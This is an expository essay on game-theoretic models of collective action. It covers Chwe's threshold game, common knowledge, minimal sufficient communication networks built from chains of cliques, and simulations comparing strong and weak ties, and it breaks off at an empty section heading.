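# Communication Networks, Common Knowledge and Collective Action

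## Coordination games, thresholds and common knowledge

A person who opposes her government may be willing to march against it if enough other people march too. Her risk of arrest is serious in a small crowd and low in a large one, and a large protest is also more likely to work. Game theorists call this a coordination game because each person wants to take an action only if enough others take it. Strikes are often coordination games, and so is buying a machine that works only with others of its kind.

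Talking obviously helps people in this position, and the game theorist Michael Chwe argued that it also matters who talks to whom. His paper *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* (2000) models people who use a communication network to tell each other whether they are willing to take part. Two groups with the same size, payoffs and willingness to act can behave differently, one marching and the other staying home, only because their members are linked differently. *Cascading Behavior in Networks*, a chapter of David Easley and Jon Kleinberg's 2010 textbook, gives a four-person version in which moving a single link changes the outcome. Testing such a claim requires holding the payoffs fixed, so the game has to be stated exactly.

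### The threshold game

Korkmaz, Kuhlman and colleagues (2014), in *Collective Action Through Common Knowledge Using A Facebook Model*, write Chwe's game in this way. Each of n people decides, at the same time as the others, whether to join or stay home. Each has a threshold, the smallest total number of participants, counting herself, at which she gains by joining. A person with threshold 3 needs two companions. A person with threshold 1 will march alone, and a person with threshold n + 1 will never march, because the group is too small to satisfy her. The payoffs are:

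| | Total reaches her threshold | Total falls short |
|---|---|---|
| She joins | 1 | −z |
| She stays home | 0 | 0 |

The positive number z represents the harm to people who join a protest that is too small, such as arrest or the loss of a job. The gain is 1 however far the crowd exceeds her threshold. De Jaegher (2009), in *All-purpose minimal sufficient networks in the threshold game*, lets the gain grow with the crowd, which is probably more realistic, but the two equilibria described below remain.

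Each person's action counts toward everyone else's threshold. A stranger across the square protects a marcher as well as a friend does. So the interaction network, the pattern of whose actions affect whose payoffs, links everyone to everyone else, even where people talk only to a few friends.

Suppose that nobody's threshold exceeds n and that nobody would join alone. The game then has at least two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which no one can gain by changing only her own choice. In one, all n people join and each gets 1, while anyone who stayed home instead would get 0. In the other, nobody joins and each gets 0, while anyone who joined alone would get −z. There may also be equilibria in which only some people join. If four people have thresholds 2, 2, 4 and 4, the two with threshold 2 can join while the others stay home, because a third person joining would bring the total only to three,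 which is below her threshold.

All n people are better off if everyone marches than if no one does, and they can still get stuck at home.

Usually a person cannot be sure how many others will turn up. Let p be the probability, in her own estimate, that enough others will join to bring the total, with her in it, up to her threshold. If she joins, she gets 1 with probability p and −z with probability 1 − p, so her expected payoff is

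p − z(1 − p) = p(1 + z) − z.

Staying home gives her 0 for certain. Joining is therefore at least as good as staying home when

p ≥ z/(1 + z).

The cut-off is 0.5 when z = 1 and 0.9 when z = 9. A person who puts the probability at 0.8 therefore expects to gain 0.6 by marching when z = 1, but to lose 1 when z = 9. As z grows, the cut-off approaches 1, so people who face real danger need to be almost certain before they march. *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* (Chwe 1999) assumes the limiting case, in which a person joins only if she knows for certain that enough others will.

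The probability p that others will turn up differs from the probability that they are willing to, because their decisions also depend on whether they expect her to turn up. Suppose two people, Ann and Ben, face z = 9. Each is either willing to march in company (threshold 2) or unwilling under any circumstances (threshold 3). Both are willing, and each puts the chance that the other is willing at 0.8. If they cannot communicate, both stay home, because 0.8 is below the 0.9 that z = 9 requires.

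Now suppose Ben tells Ann that he is willing, but Ann tells him nothing. Ann knows that Ben is willing, but Ben still puts the chance that Ann is willing at 0.8, so he stays home. Ann can work this out, so she stays home too. Her new information doesn't help either of them until she answers him. If z = 1, they can march without communicating, because 0.8 is above one half.

Even after Ann answers, the two can participate together but won't necessarily do so, because both staying home remains an equilibrium even when two people know everything about each other. Chwe assumed that where several equilibria exist, people arrive at the one with the most participation. We can therefore use the theory to work out how much participation a network makes possible, but not whether people will actually participate.

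### Free riding

Much writing on collective action deals with free riding rather than coordination. The economist Mancur Olson argued that groups fail to act because each member would prefer to let the others do the work. Suppose a successful protest adds 3 to the payoff of everyone in the city, marching subtracts 1 from the marcher's payoff, and no single marcher decides the result. If the others march, a person gets 2 by joining them and 3 by staying home. If the others stay home, she gets −1 by marching and 0 by staying home. She does better at home in either case, so being certain that everyone else will march doesn't change her choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

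In the threshold game, a person who stays home gets 0 even when the protest succeeds, so the decision to join depends on how certain they are that enough others will join too. Chwe (2001) argued in *Rational Ritual* that a group has to change what its members want to do to overcome free riding, for instance with fines or the prospect of dealing with the same people again, whereas it needs only to assure them that others will take part to solve a coordination problem. Chwe added that imposing fines is itself a coordination problem, since people usually want to help punish shirkers only if others will help too.

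The members of a group can want different things, as long as joining does not become less attractive to any of them as numbers grow. Chwe's example is a protest with militants who will come if a few others do, moderates who need a large turnout to make it respectable, and hangers-on who like crowds and have no interest in the cause.

The payoff of zero for staying home fits some cases better than others. It fits the Apple Macintosh of 1984, another of Chwe's examples. Macintosh users could easily exchange data only with one another, and software companies had little reason to write for a machine that few people owned, so each buyer wanted others to buy one too, and nobody could benefit without buying one. The zero fits protests less well, because people who stay home also benefit if a dictator falls. It then makes sense only if taking part brings some reward of its own, and this assumption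 may be wrong. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, in *Protests as Strategic Games*, found signs of free riding among potential marchers in Hong Kong. Oliver (1993) reviewed the field in *Formal Models of Collective Action* and concluded that no single formal model can capture every type of collective action. The threshold game models the type in which joining is more attractive when others join.

### Granovetter's crowd

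The idea of a threshold predates Chwe's papers. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, used it to argue against sociologists' tendency to infer the preferences of a crowd's members from what the crowd did. He reasoned that the risk of arrest falls as a riot grows, and that people differ in how much safety they require and in what they get out of rioting. A person's threshold is the number of others she must see rioting before she joins. This number excludes the person herself, so each of Granovetter's thresholds is one lower than the corresponding threshold in Chwe's game.

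Suppose 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99, where a person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody joins because everyone else needs at least two others to be rioting. A newspaper would describe the first crowd as a radical mob and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker, even though 99 of the 100 people have the same thresholds in both.

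Granovetter also gave a general method for finding where such a process stops. Let F(x) be the share of the crowd whose thresholds are at or below x, with thresholds now expressed as shares of the crowd, and let r(t) be the share rioting at time t. Everyone whose threshold the crowd has already reached will be rioting in the next period, so

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. In the altered crowd F(0) is 0.01, because one person in a hundred needs no company, and F(0.01) is still 0.01. The process halts there.

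If we treat the altered crowd as a threshold game and count each person herself, the thresholds are now 1, 3, 3, 4, 5 and so on up to 100. None exceeds 100, so a riot of all 100 people is still an equilibrium. The riot doesn't spread beyond the window-breaker because the two people with threshold 3 are each waiting for the other. If those two assured each other in a single conversation that they would go together, they and the window-breaker would make three, the person with threshold 4 would follow, and others would join in turn until all 100 were rioting. The people in Granovetter's model cannot coordinate in this way because they respond only to what they have already seen.

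One group can need far more communication than another even when both have the same equilibria. De Jaegher compared two groups of ten people, with thresholds that count the person herself. In the first group, the thresholds are 2, 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 10. If the two people with a threshold of 2 agree to act, their action can lead everyone else to join. In the second group, the thresholds are 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 10, with a second 10 at the end. Any party of fewer than ten includes someone whose threshold is larger than the party, so nobody can safely act unless all ten agree to act together. In both groups, the only equilibria are that everyone acts or no one does.

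### Shared and common knowledge

People need a particular kind of knowledge to act together. A group has shared knowledge of a fact if everyone in it knows the fact. Everyone may also know that everyone knows it, and so on for some finite number of levels. If the levels continue without end, the group has common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), which calls shared knowledge "mutual knowledge", gives the example of students who each know that their instructor will be late. Each may think she is the only one who knows. When one of them says it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but the fact becomes common knowledge.

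Chwe gives the example of two co-workers separated by the crowd on a packed bus. As the doors open, a mutual acquaintance on the pavement shouts to them to come and have a drink. Each would like to go, but only if the other does. If one of them does not know whether the other heard, she stays on the bus. Suppose she sees him look up at the shout, but cannot tell whether he has seen her. She knows that he heard, but he may not know that she did, in which case he will stay on, so she stays on too. Even if he does know, she may not know that he knows, and so on. Eye contact at the moment of the shout removes all these doubts at once, and they get off.

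Most of this knowledge becomes unnecessary if the person shouting is the man's girlfriend and he would get off for her whatever his colleague did. The colleague then needs to know only that the man heard her.

The philosopher David Lewis, influenced by Thomas Schelling's work on coordination, gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969). The game theorist Robert Aumann gave it a now standard mathematical form in 1976, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy the first mathematical treatment was in a 1967 technical report by Friedell. The mathematical definition starts from a list of possible states of the world. A person knows something if it is true in every state that she cannot rule out. For an event E, K(E) is the event that everyone knows E, and K(K(E)) is the event that everyone knows that everyone knows E. E is common knowledge when K(E),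 K(K(E)), K(K(K(E))) and so on all hold.

Ann and Ben's case has four states, since each may or may not be willing. After Ben's message, Ann can tell all four apart. Ben knows only his own mind, so when he is willing, he cannot tell whether Ann is too. Their joint willingness is therefore not even shared knowledge. If Ann then answers him face to face, both can tell all four states apart, each can see that the other can, and no level of doubt remains. When messages may get lost, however, each confirmation needs its own confirmation, and in Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game no finite number of them is enough. *Relaxing Common Belief for Social Networks* (2020) cites this game as a source of "common knowledge paradoxes".

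Common knowledge may not require anyone to think through an endless series of "she knows that he knows". For people on a bus, eye contact may be enough. Everyday habits suggest that people distinguish between common knowledge and something each person knows separately. A party invitation usually goes out with the guest list showing, so that people can see who else might come, while a change of address can go to the same people by blind copy.

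Chwe also cites the price of bread in Egypt. When President Sadat tried to raise it in 1977, major riots broke out. Later governments instead gradually made the loaves smaller or quietly mixed cheaper corn flour into the wheat. Each household could notice the change in its own loaf without knowing how many others had noticed theirs. The example is only suggestive, because a slightly smaller loaf is also easier to miss than a higher price.

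### Links and shapes

A communication network consists of people and the links along which they tell each other their thresholds. A directed link runs one way. When Ben spoke to Ann and she did not reply, there was a link from Ben to Ann, so she learned his threshold but he did not learn hers. A two-way link amounts to one directed link each way. A person's neighbours are the people with links to her, and the distance between two people is the number of links on the shortest path from one to the other.

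A few shapes come up again and again. In a clique every member communicates directly with every other. In a star one person in the centre has a link to each of the rest, who have no links among themselves. People on a line have links to those on either side, and joining the two ends of the line makes a circle. With five people and two-way links, the shapes compare as follows:

| Shape | Number of links | Neighbours per person | Do a person's neighbours talk to each other? |
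|---|---|---|---|
| Clique | 10 | 4 | Yes |
| Star | 4 | 4 for the centre, 1 for the rest | No |
| Circle | 5 | 2 | No |
| Line | 4 | 1 at the ends, 2 in between | No |

A grid arranges people in rows and columns and links them to those nearby. Some authors link each person to the four people directly above, below and beside her. Easley and Kleinberg's chapter also includes the diagonals, for a total of eight links. The choice matters because, with diagonal links, some of a person's neighbours are also neighbours of each other.

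The last column of the table is the most relevant to common knowledge. The centre of a five-person star knows all five thresholds, but each of the others knows only her own and the centre's. On a circle each person knows three thresholds, and her two neighbours do not hear from each other. In a clique everyone knows all five, and if they also know that the network is a clique, they know that the others do too. Chwe assumes that the whole network is common knowledge. Korkmaz, Capra and colleagues (2018), in *Coordination and Common Knowledge on Communication Networks*, call this global network knowledge and contrast it with local network knowledge, in which a person knows only her own links. With only local knowledge, a member of a clique hears from everyone but cannot tell whether the others hear from one another.

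## The networks that are sufficient in Chwe's model

When the whole network is common knowledge, each person knows who hears from whom, but she learns only what her own neighbours tell her. In *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks*, Chwe worked out which networks give everyone enough information to act. These networks consist of cliques arranged in order, with leaders at the front and followers who hear from everyone ahead of them.

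### Willing and unwilling people

Each person in the 2000 model is either willing or unwilling to take part, and at first only she knows which. An unwilling person does better staying home whatever the others do. A willing person has a threshold and faces the payoffs of the threshold game with z = 1. The lecture slides *Play on networks 3* (2005) present the model this way. Everyone knows the threshold that each other person has if willing. In the 1999 paper, Chwe kept the thresholds private, so Ann learned Ben's threshold through a link from him to her. The reasoning is the same in both versions because a person with threshold n + 1 behaves exactly like an unwilling one.

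Each of n people is either willing or unwilling, so the group can be in any of 2ⁿ states. Each person tells the people she has links to whether she is willing, and then everyone decides at the same time. A message travels only one link, and much of what follows depends on this assumption. If Cara talks to Ben and Ben talks to Ann, Ann learns whether Ben is willing but not what Ben heard from Cara.

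A person who hears from k others knows nothing about the remaining n − 1 − k, so there are 2ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵏ states she cannot tell apart. In a group of four, someone with two neighbours is left with two such states. Her strategy gives an action for every state, but it must give the same action in states she cannot tell apart. She also has prior beliefs, the probabilities she puts on the states before anyone speaks, and she revises them when she hears from her neighbours. An equilibrium is now a set of these strategies rather than a set of single choices.

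Chwe calls a network sufficient if, for any prior beliefs, there is an equilibrium in which everyone joins when everyone is willing. A clique of the whole group is always sufficient if nobody's threshold exceeds n. In this clique, everyone knows the state, and each willing person does best to join if all the others do. A sufficient network may contain unnecessary links, so Chwe looked for minimal sufficient networks, which stop being sufficient if any link is removed.

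### Why the prior beliefs drop out

Suppose four people with threshold 3 have no links, and each thinks that each of the others is willing with probability 0.9, independently. The chance that at least two of the other three are willing is then 0.972. With z = 1, a person needs a probability of only 0.5, so all four can march. If that 0.9 were 0.1, the chance would fall to 0.028 and they would all stay home. A network with no links would therefore count as sufficient if Chwe had asked only about optimists.

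Requiring a network to succeed for every prior amounts to requiring certainty that enough others will join. Suppose Ann cannot rule out some state in which too few others would join her. Under some prior, she gives that state a probability of 99 per cent after hearing from her neighbours. Her expected payoff from joining is then 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98, so she stays home and the network fails. If enough others would join in every state she cannot rule out, she gets 1 by joining, whatever probabilities she gives those states and whatever the size of z.

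We can test a network with a single pessimistic prior, under which each person is almost certainly unwilling to participate. Ann then doesn't count on anyone she doesn't hear from, and she knows that the others reason the same way. *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang, 2026) describes Chwe's participants as building exact common knowledge among themselves, so that the only obstacle is a lack of the right links. In later models, the question is how much confidence short of certainty is enough.

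### Three people with threshold 2

The simplest examples come from the 1999 paper. Ann, Ben and Cara all have threshold 2, so any two of them could march together. A threshold can be anything from 1 to 4, and a person with threshold 4 never marches. We write the thresholds in the order Ann, Ben, Cara, so the true state is 222. The table shows three networks and the states each person cannot rule out in each.

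| Who talks to whom | Ann | Ben | Cara | Who marches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben to each other, Ben to Cara | 221, 222, 223, 224 | 221, 222, 223, 224 | 122, 222, 322, 422 | Ann and Ben |
| The same, and Ann to Cara | 221, 222, 223, 224 | 221, 222, 223, 224 | 222 | All three |
| Ann to Cara, Ben to Cara | All 16 states with Ann at 2 | All 16 states with Ben at 2 | 222 | Nobody |

In the top row, Ann and Ben each know that the other has threshold 2 and has heard the same about them, so they march without needing to know anything about Cara. Cara knows that Ben has threshold 2, but whether he marches depends on what Ann told him, which Cara doesn't know. If Ann's threshold is 1 or 2, Ben marches with her. If it is 3 or 4, he can't be sure of anyone, so he won't march. Cara stays home because she might be marching alone.

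A link from Ann to Cara solves Cara's problem. Ann's and Ben's knowledge stays the same, but Cara now knows that Ann's threshold is 2 and that Ben knows this, so all three march.

In the bottom row Cara knows all three thresholds and so knows that everyone would gain by marching. Ann knows only her own threshold, so she cannot rule out 244, in which neither of the others would ever march, and she stays home. Ben stays home for the same reason. Cara knows that neither of them has heard from anyone, so she stays home too. If she answered Ann, the two of them could march, and if she answered Ben as well, all three could.

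### The square and the kite

Now suppose Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan all have threshold 3. In the square, each person talks to the two people beside them, with Ann opposite Cara and Ben opposite Dan. In the kite, Ann, Ben and Cara all talk to one another, and Dan talks only to Cara. Both networks have four two-way links.

In the square, Ann hears that Ben and Dan both have threshold 3. The three of them would be enough for a march, but Ann can't be sure that Ben will come. Ben also hears from Cara, and Ann doesn't, so for all Ann knows, Cara has threshold 5 and will never march. In that case Ben would know about Cara and would need both Ann and Dan. He doesn't hear from Dan, who might have threshold 5 too, so Ben would stay home. Dan would stay home for the same reason, because he would need Ben and doesn't hear from him. Ann therefore can't count on either neighbour, and she stays home. The other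 three reason in the same way, so nobody marches.

Let E be the event that at least three people have threshold 3. Everyone in the square knows E, so K(E) holds. But Ann does not know Cara's threshold, and if it were 5, Ben would not know E. Ann therefore does not know that Ben knows E, so K(K(E)) does not hold, and the march fails because this second level of knowledge is missing.

In the kite's triangle, Ann again hears from two people with threshold 3, but this time those two, Ben and Cara, also hear from each other. Ann therefore knows that Ben and Cara each know of three people with threshold 3, and they know the same about her. The three of them march. Dan hears only from Cara and can't tell whether she has enough companions without him, so he stays home.

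The kite differs from the square for Ann because her neighbours in the kite know each other. Chwe points out that neither the number of links nor the number of neighbours per person can explain the difference. Ann and Ben each have two neighbours in the kite, as everyone does in the square.

*Common Knowledge on Networks* (2015), which adapts Chwe's rule for simulations, describes a shortcut for Ann's reasoning. She uses a simpler rule, based only on her neighbours' own interests, to work out which of them are already certain to take part, and she joins if there are enough of them. This seems simple enough for an ordinary person deciding whether to go to a demonstration with friends.

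A small change to either network is enough to bring in everyone. If Ann and Cara start talking across the square, it becomes two triangles that share a side, Ann–Ben–Cara and Ann–Cara–Dan. The people in each triangle can march, so all four do. In the kite, Dan joins once Ann and Ben talk to him, as Cara already does, and nobody needs to hear from him. The next table counts one-way links and assumes that people march if they can be certain that enough others will march with them.

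| Network, all thresholds 3 | One-way links | Marchers if all four are willing | Whose unwillingness still leaves three marching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 8 | 0 | No one's |
| Kite | 8 | 3 | Dan's |
| Triangle that talks to Dan | 9 | 4 | Dan's |
| Square with one diagonal | 10 | 4 | Ben's or Dan's |
| Clique of four | 12 | 4 | Anyone's |

Ignoring who occupies which position, this group has two minimal sufficient networks, the triangle that talks to Dan and the square with one diagonal. The definition of sufficiency covers only the state in which everyone is willing. The extra links in the clique of four are redundant in that state, but the last column shows that they let any three people march when the fourth backs out.

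### Cliques arranged in chains

According to Chwe's theorem, every minimal sufficient network consists of cliques that together include everyone. A clique can be a single person. The cliques form one or more chains, each starting from a leading clique. Along a chain, everyone in a clique talks to everyone in all the later cliques, and nobody talks to anyone in an earlier one.

To see why the leaders form a clique, take the smallest set of people such that some of them would march if everyone in the set were willing and no one else was. Any member who marches must hear from all the others. If she did not hear from Dan, for example, she would still march when he was unwilling, so a smaller set would be enough. The set also cannot include anyone who would stay home, because the marchers do not need that person. Everyone in the set therefore marches, and so hears from everyone else in it.

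The chains arise because messages travel only one link. Suppose Ann talks to Ben, who would not march without her, and Ben talks to Cara, who would not march without him. Cara hears that Ben is willing but doesn't hear what Ann told him, so she needs to hear from Ann directly, as in the three-person example. In a network with no unnecessary links, anyone who talks to one of the people Cara hears from must talk to Cara too.

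De Jaegher derives the rest of the structure from this rule. If messages run in a loop from Ann to Ben to Cara and back to Ann, the rule implies that each of them talks to both of the others, so they form a clique. If one member of a clique talks to someone in another clique, the rule implies that everyone in the first talks to everyone in the second. If anyone in the second also talked back, the two would be a single clique.

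But the square with one diagonal breaks the rule. Ben talks to Ann and Ann talks to Dan, but Ben doesn't talk to Dan. This can happen because Ann and Cara can march with either Ben or Dan, so Ann doesn't rely on Ben in particular. Chwe's theorem allows for such overlapping cliques. De Jaegher excludes them with a stricter definition of "minimal". Under this definition, a network has a wasted link if some of its members could ignore a message and still march, even if other people would then drop out. Ann and Cara could ignore Dan and march with Ben, so De Jaegher doesn't count the square with a diagonal as minimal. The two definitions give different lists of networks, but in every network on either list, the first people to move form a clique.

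A group with thresholds 2, 2, 4 and 4 has only one minimal sufficient network. The two people with threshold 2 talk to each other and don't need to hear from anyone else. They each also talk to both people with threshold 4, who talk to each other, because a person with threshold 4 needs all three others to take part. This network has 8 one-way links, compared with 12 in a clique of four.

The slides give a larger example with two leading cliques, in which twelve people have thresholds 1, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 6, 6, 9, 9 and 9. The person with threshold 1 leads alone, and the two with threshold 3 can follow her, which makes three. The four people with threshold 4 can start separately, because together they meet their threshold. The two with threshold 6 can follow those four, and the three with threshold 9 can follow these six, which makes nine. Nobody in either chain needs to hear from anyone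 in the other.

Chwe interprets the cliques as social roles, from initial adopters through followers to late adopters. Through communication, people in each role learn about those in earlier roles, and people who have to act together gain common knowledge. Everyone in the model decides at once, so the roles follow an order of reasoning rather than time. The interpretation still gives a precise meaning to the everyday idea that a movement has a core whose members know each other.

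The theorem also lets us count the links that De Jaegher's two groups of ten need. With thresholds 2, 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 10, the two people with threshold 2 talk to each other and each later person hears from everyone before her, which takes 46 one-way links. With thresholds 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 10 and a second 10, the only minimal sufficient network is a clique of all ten, which has 90 links. Even 46 is a lot for what looks like a simple bandwagon, because people in Chwe's model can't watch a crowd grow and have to hear from each person separately.

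### Many networks for one group

Chwe's examples tend to put people with the same threshold in the same clique, and people with lower thresholds ahead of those with higher ones. De Jaegher shows that neither pattern holds in general, using a group of eighteen people with thresholds 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 10, 10 and 10. One of the group's minimal sufficient networks sorts people by threshold. Another is a long bandwagon made up almost entirely of one-person cliques. A third consists of separate parts of ten, five and three people, each of which can march without hearing from the other two.

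In some of the networks, cautious people lead and bold ones follow. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara have threshold 3 and form the leading clique, while Dan has threshold 2. Dan needs only one companion, but hearing from Cara alone doesn't reassure him, because she will march only if Ann and Ben are willing too. He needs to hear from all three, so he marches only as the fourth person, as if his threshold were 4. In the group of eighteen, a person with threshold 2 who follows a leading clique of ten behaves as if her threshold were 11.

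This is a second reason for Granovetter's warning against inferring people's preferences from what they do in a crowd. Dan is the boldest of the four, but anyone who saw how much assurance he wanted would think he was the most cautious.

When many networks are sufficient, the people in the model have to settle on one, and a network designed for one set of thresholds may fail if a single person's threshold changes. De Jaegher's solution is a core-periphery network. Let t be the highest threshold in the group. Any t people form the core, a clique whose members each talk to everybody outside it. The people outside don't need to talk to anyone.

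If everyone is willing, each member of the core knows that t people are willing and that they all know it. No threshold in the group is higher than t, so the whole core marches. Each person outside the core hears from t people who are certain to march, and joins them. This works no matter who has which threshold, so the network is sufficient for every population with the same size and highest threshold, and people can use it without knowing anything else about each other.

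The core-periphery network has t(t − 1) one-way links inside the core and t(n − t) from the core to everyone else, for a total of t(n − 1). For the group of eighteen, that is 170 links, compared with 306 in a clique of everyone. With a thousand people and a highest threshold of 10, the core-periphery network has 9,990 links and the clique has 999,000. The difference disappears as t approaches n, because the core then contains nearly everyone.

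The core-periphery network isn't always minimal. For the group with thresholds 2, 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 10, the core is the whole group, so the network has 90 links when 46 would be enough. De Jaegher therefore requires only that the network be minimal for at least one population with the same size and highest threshold. If people don't know each other's thresholds and t is more than half the group, the core-periphery network is the only one that meets this requirement. Larger groups may have room for two or more separate cores.

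De Jaegher compares the core to a committee whose agreement reassures everyone else. Any t people can form the core, so they could be drawn at random, but somebody would still have to organise the draw and everyone would have to learn who was chosen. De Jaegher acknowledges that this arrangement is fragile. Losing a message from one core member could stop everyone from marching, and an opponent who can arrest one person would target the core. If ten people all have threshold 2 and are organised as a core of two with eight followers, arresting one core member stops everyone, whereas eight could still march after an arrest if the ten had formed five separate pairs.

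More fundamentally, groups of people may not often contain large enough cliques. *Relaxing Common Belief for Social Networks* argues that Chwe's condition is unlikely to hold in many of the graphs researchers use to model social networks.

### Choosing among equilibria

A sufficient network guarantees only that a good equilibrium exists. Everyone staying home is usually an equilibrium too, and Chwe assumed that people reach the equilibrium with the most participation.

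That equilibrium is well defined. The procedure for finding it starts with every willing person joining, whatever she hears. Everyone who would do better by staying home then drops out, and this step repeats until nobody else wants to leave. Joining never becomes more attractive as people leave, so nobody who has dropped out has a reason to come back. The result is an equilibrium that includes everyone who joins in any other equilibrium. Rospuskova and colleagues find the largest equilibrium in much the same way in a game where people need only their neighbours to act with them. If nobody acts in the largest equilibrium, nobody acts in any equilibrium.

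No one does worse in the largest equilibrium than in a smaller one, because additional participants never hurt anyone in this game. If the players could meet and choose an equilibrium, no one would have a reason to object to the largest. This is probably the best defence of Chwe's assumption, and it is stronger here than in games where people want to coordinate but disagree about what to do.

People can know everything about each other's willingness and still be unsure what the others will do. Suppose four willing people with threshold 4 form a clique, and the penalty is a mild z = 1. If Ann treats each of the others' decisions as a coin toss, she puts the chance that all three will join at 1/8, and her expected payoff from joining is 1/8 − 7/8 = −0.75. She stays home even though the four have common knowledge that they are all willing. Game theorists call an equilibrium risk dominant if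 it is the safer choice for people who are this uncertain about each other. De Jaegher notes that when the penalty is large, the equilibrium in which everyone acts is risk dominated, even though it is the outcome everyone prefers.

Extra links can even add ways for coordination to fail. In a clique of four with threshold 3, any three willing people could march. But if Ben, Cara and Dan each wait to hear that all the others are willing, Ann does best to wait for all of them too. Everyone waiting for everyone else is therefore also an equilibrium, and in it nobody marches if Dan turns out to be unwilling. This exact failure cannot happen in the square with one diagonal, because Ben and Dan do not hear from each other and so cannot wait for each other.

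*Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks* (2026) raises the general objection that assuming people play a particular equilibrium replaces the question of how they coordinate on an action with the question of how they coordinate on an equilibrium. Chwe's model explains how people learn who is willing, but not how they coordinate on an equilibrium. De Jaegher says the same of the version with people who may be unavailable. The paper does cite laboratory experiments by Cooper and colleagues (1992), in which players who could talk before a game of this kind then played the efficient equilibrium. Those players told each other what they meant to do, whereas Chwe's people say only whether they are willing.

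One part of Chwe's theory holds without the assumption. When people require certainty, the square's only equilibrium is for everyone to stay home, while the kite also has an equilibrium in which three people march. The kite therefore can't do worse than the square, however people choose among equilibria. The model gives a firm explanation of why some groups fail, but it can't predict which of two sufficient networks will work better in practice.

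Changing what people learn through their links can remove the bad equilibrium. In *Coordination structures* (Rosa-García and Kiss, 2011), people act one after another in a fixed order, and a link lets the later of two people see what the earlier one did. In the paper's example, four colleagues each prefer Linux to Windows if at least three of them use it. Suppose three of the colleagues are all linked to one another. The last of the three to choose will adopt Linux if she sees that the other two have. The second can count on this, so she adopts if she sees that the first has. The first can therefore count on both of them, and adopts. The fourth colleague infers all this without seeing anyone's choice and adopts as well. Everyone adopting Linux is therefore the only equilibrium.

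When the four colleagues form a square, the good outcome is possible but not guaranteed. Someone who sees one neighbour adopt can't be sure that the colleague opposite her will, and waiting until two others have adopted can keep everyone on Windows. The triangle does better, even though it has one link fewer. Rosa-García and Kiss prove that when everyone has the same threshold t, a clique of t people is both necessary and sufficient to rule out failure for every order of moves. When thresholds differ and are private, a large enough clique still rules out failure, but so do some other networks.

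Cliques matter in both models, but for different reasons. In Chwe's model, people use them to find out whether enough others are willing to take part. Rosa-García and Kiss assume that people already know this, and use cliques to make sure that others will follow a first move. A real protest usually involves both problems, and in a dangerous one, the first to act may be in prison before anyone can follow them.

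## How network shapes compare in simulations and models of spread

A message travels only one link in the 2000 model, but news of a planned march usually reaches friends of friends too. In the simulations in Chwe's 1999 paper, knowledge travels one link further each period. After one period a person knows the thresholds of the people who talk to her, and after two she also knows the thresholds of the people who talk to them. She joins once she is certain that enough others will. People never forget what they learn, so participation never falls, and networks can be compared by how quickly people join.

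### Who joins early

Chwe simulated groups of 30 people, with two people at each threshold from 1 to 15. Each person had two neighbours drawn at random. Those who joined early tended to have low thresholds, but those who joined late didn't necessarily have high ones. People with threshold 1 join regardless of what they hear. Among the rest, joining times varied more at low thresholds than at high ones, so network position mattered most for people with low thresholds.

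This is partly because a person with threshold 15, who needs 14 companions, has to wait at least three periods whatever her position in the network. Everyone has two neighbours, so she can know of at most 2 other people after one period, 6 after two and 14 after three. Soon after that, she can know of nearly everyone. A person with threshold 2 joins after one period if a neighbour has threshold 1, but if both her neighbours are very cautious, she has to wait for news from further away. Thirty people is a small group, however, and position might matter more for cautious people in a city, where news takes longer to spread.

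### Strong and weak ties

Strong ties link people to close friends, who tend to know one another, and weak ties link them to acquaintances, who tend not to. Granovetter argued in 1973 that weak ties spread information further, because news passed among close friends keeps reaching people who have already heard it. But studies of activists have found that strong ties encouraged participation and weak ties did not.

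To compare the two, Chwe scattered people at random over a square and gave them all the same threshold. He drew each of a person's neighbours from the three nearest people with probability p, and otherwise from the whole population. The networks contained an average of 18.5 closed triangles of links when p was 0 and 105.4 when p was 1, so a high p resembles a network of close friends.

When everyone has threshold θ, a person joins in period t if and only if the people she knows about by then, counting herself, include θ people who are all within t links of one another. In period 1, those θ people must form a clique. Later they can be farther apart, because each has had time to hear about the others.

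The table applies the rule to two large networks in which everyone has four two-way links, and gives the highest threshold at which people join by each period. In the first network, people form a circle and talk to the two nearest people on each side, so many of a person's neighbours know each other. In the second, links branch outwards without closing a loop.

| Period | Circle with four neighbours each | Branching network with four neighbours each |
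|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 9 | 17 |

People with threshold 3 join one period sooner on the circle than on the branching network, but people with threshold 17 join in period 4 on the branching network and not until period 8 on the circle. In Chwe's simulations, strong ties also worked better when thresholds were low, and weak ties worked better when they were high. This is because a small group can form once a few people learn about each other, which happens quickly through strong ties, but a large group needs news of many people.

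The advantage of weak ties depends on news passing accurately from person to person. Someone with threshold 17 has to be certain about strangers four links away, which seems difficult if there are informers or people exaggerate their courage.

### Fragile crowds

Granovetter's riot collapsed when one person's threshold changed. Chwe tested how general this is by placing the same 30 people on a line, from boldest on the left to most cautious on the right. Each of a person's neighbours was drawn from the people to their left with probability q, and otherwise from the whole group. When q was 1, news travelled only from bolder people to more cautious ones, much as in Granovetter's crowd.

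If the two people with threshold 1 have threshold 2 instead, four people have threshold 2, and any two of them could start. But if news travels only to the right, the first person hears from nobody and stays home, the second can't count on the first, and nobody joins. If some links also run to the left, two of the four can learn about each other and begin. Chwe concluded that the crowd's fragility depends heavily on communication never being reciprocal. In a 1996 working paper, Chwe had already written, more broadly, that bandwagon models overstate the fragility of collective action.

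### Fewer links and scattered insurgents

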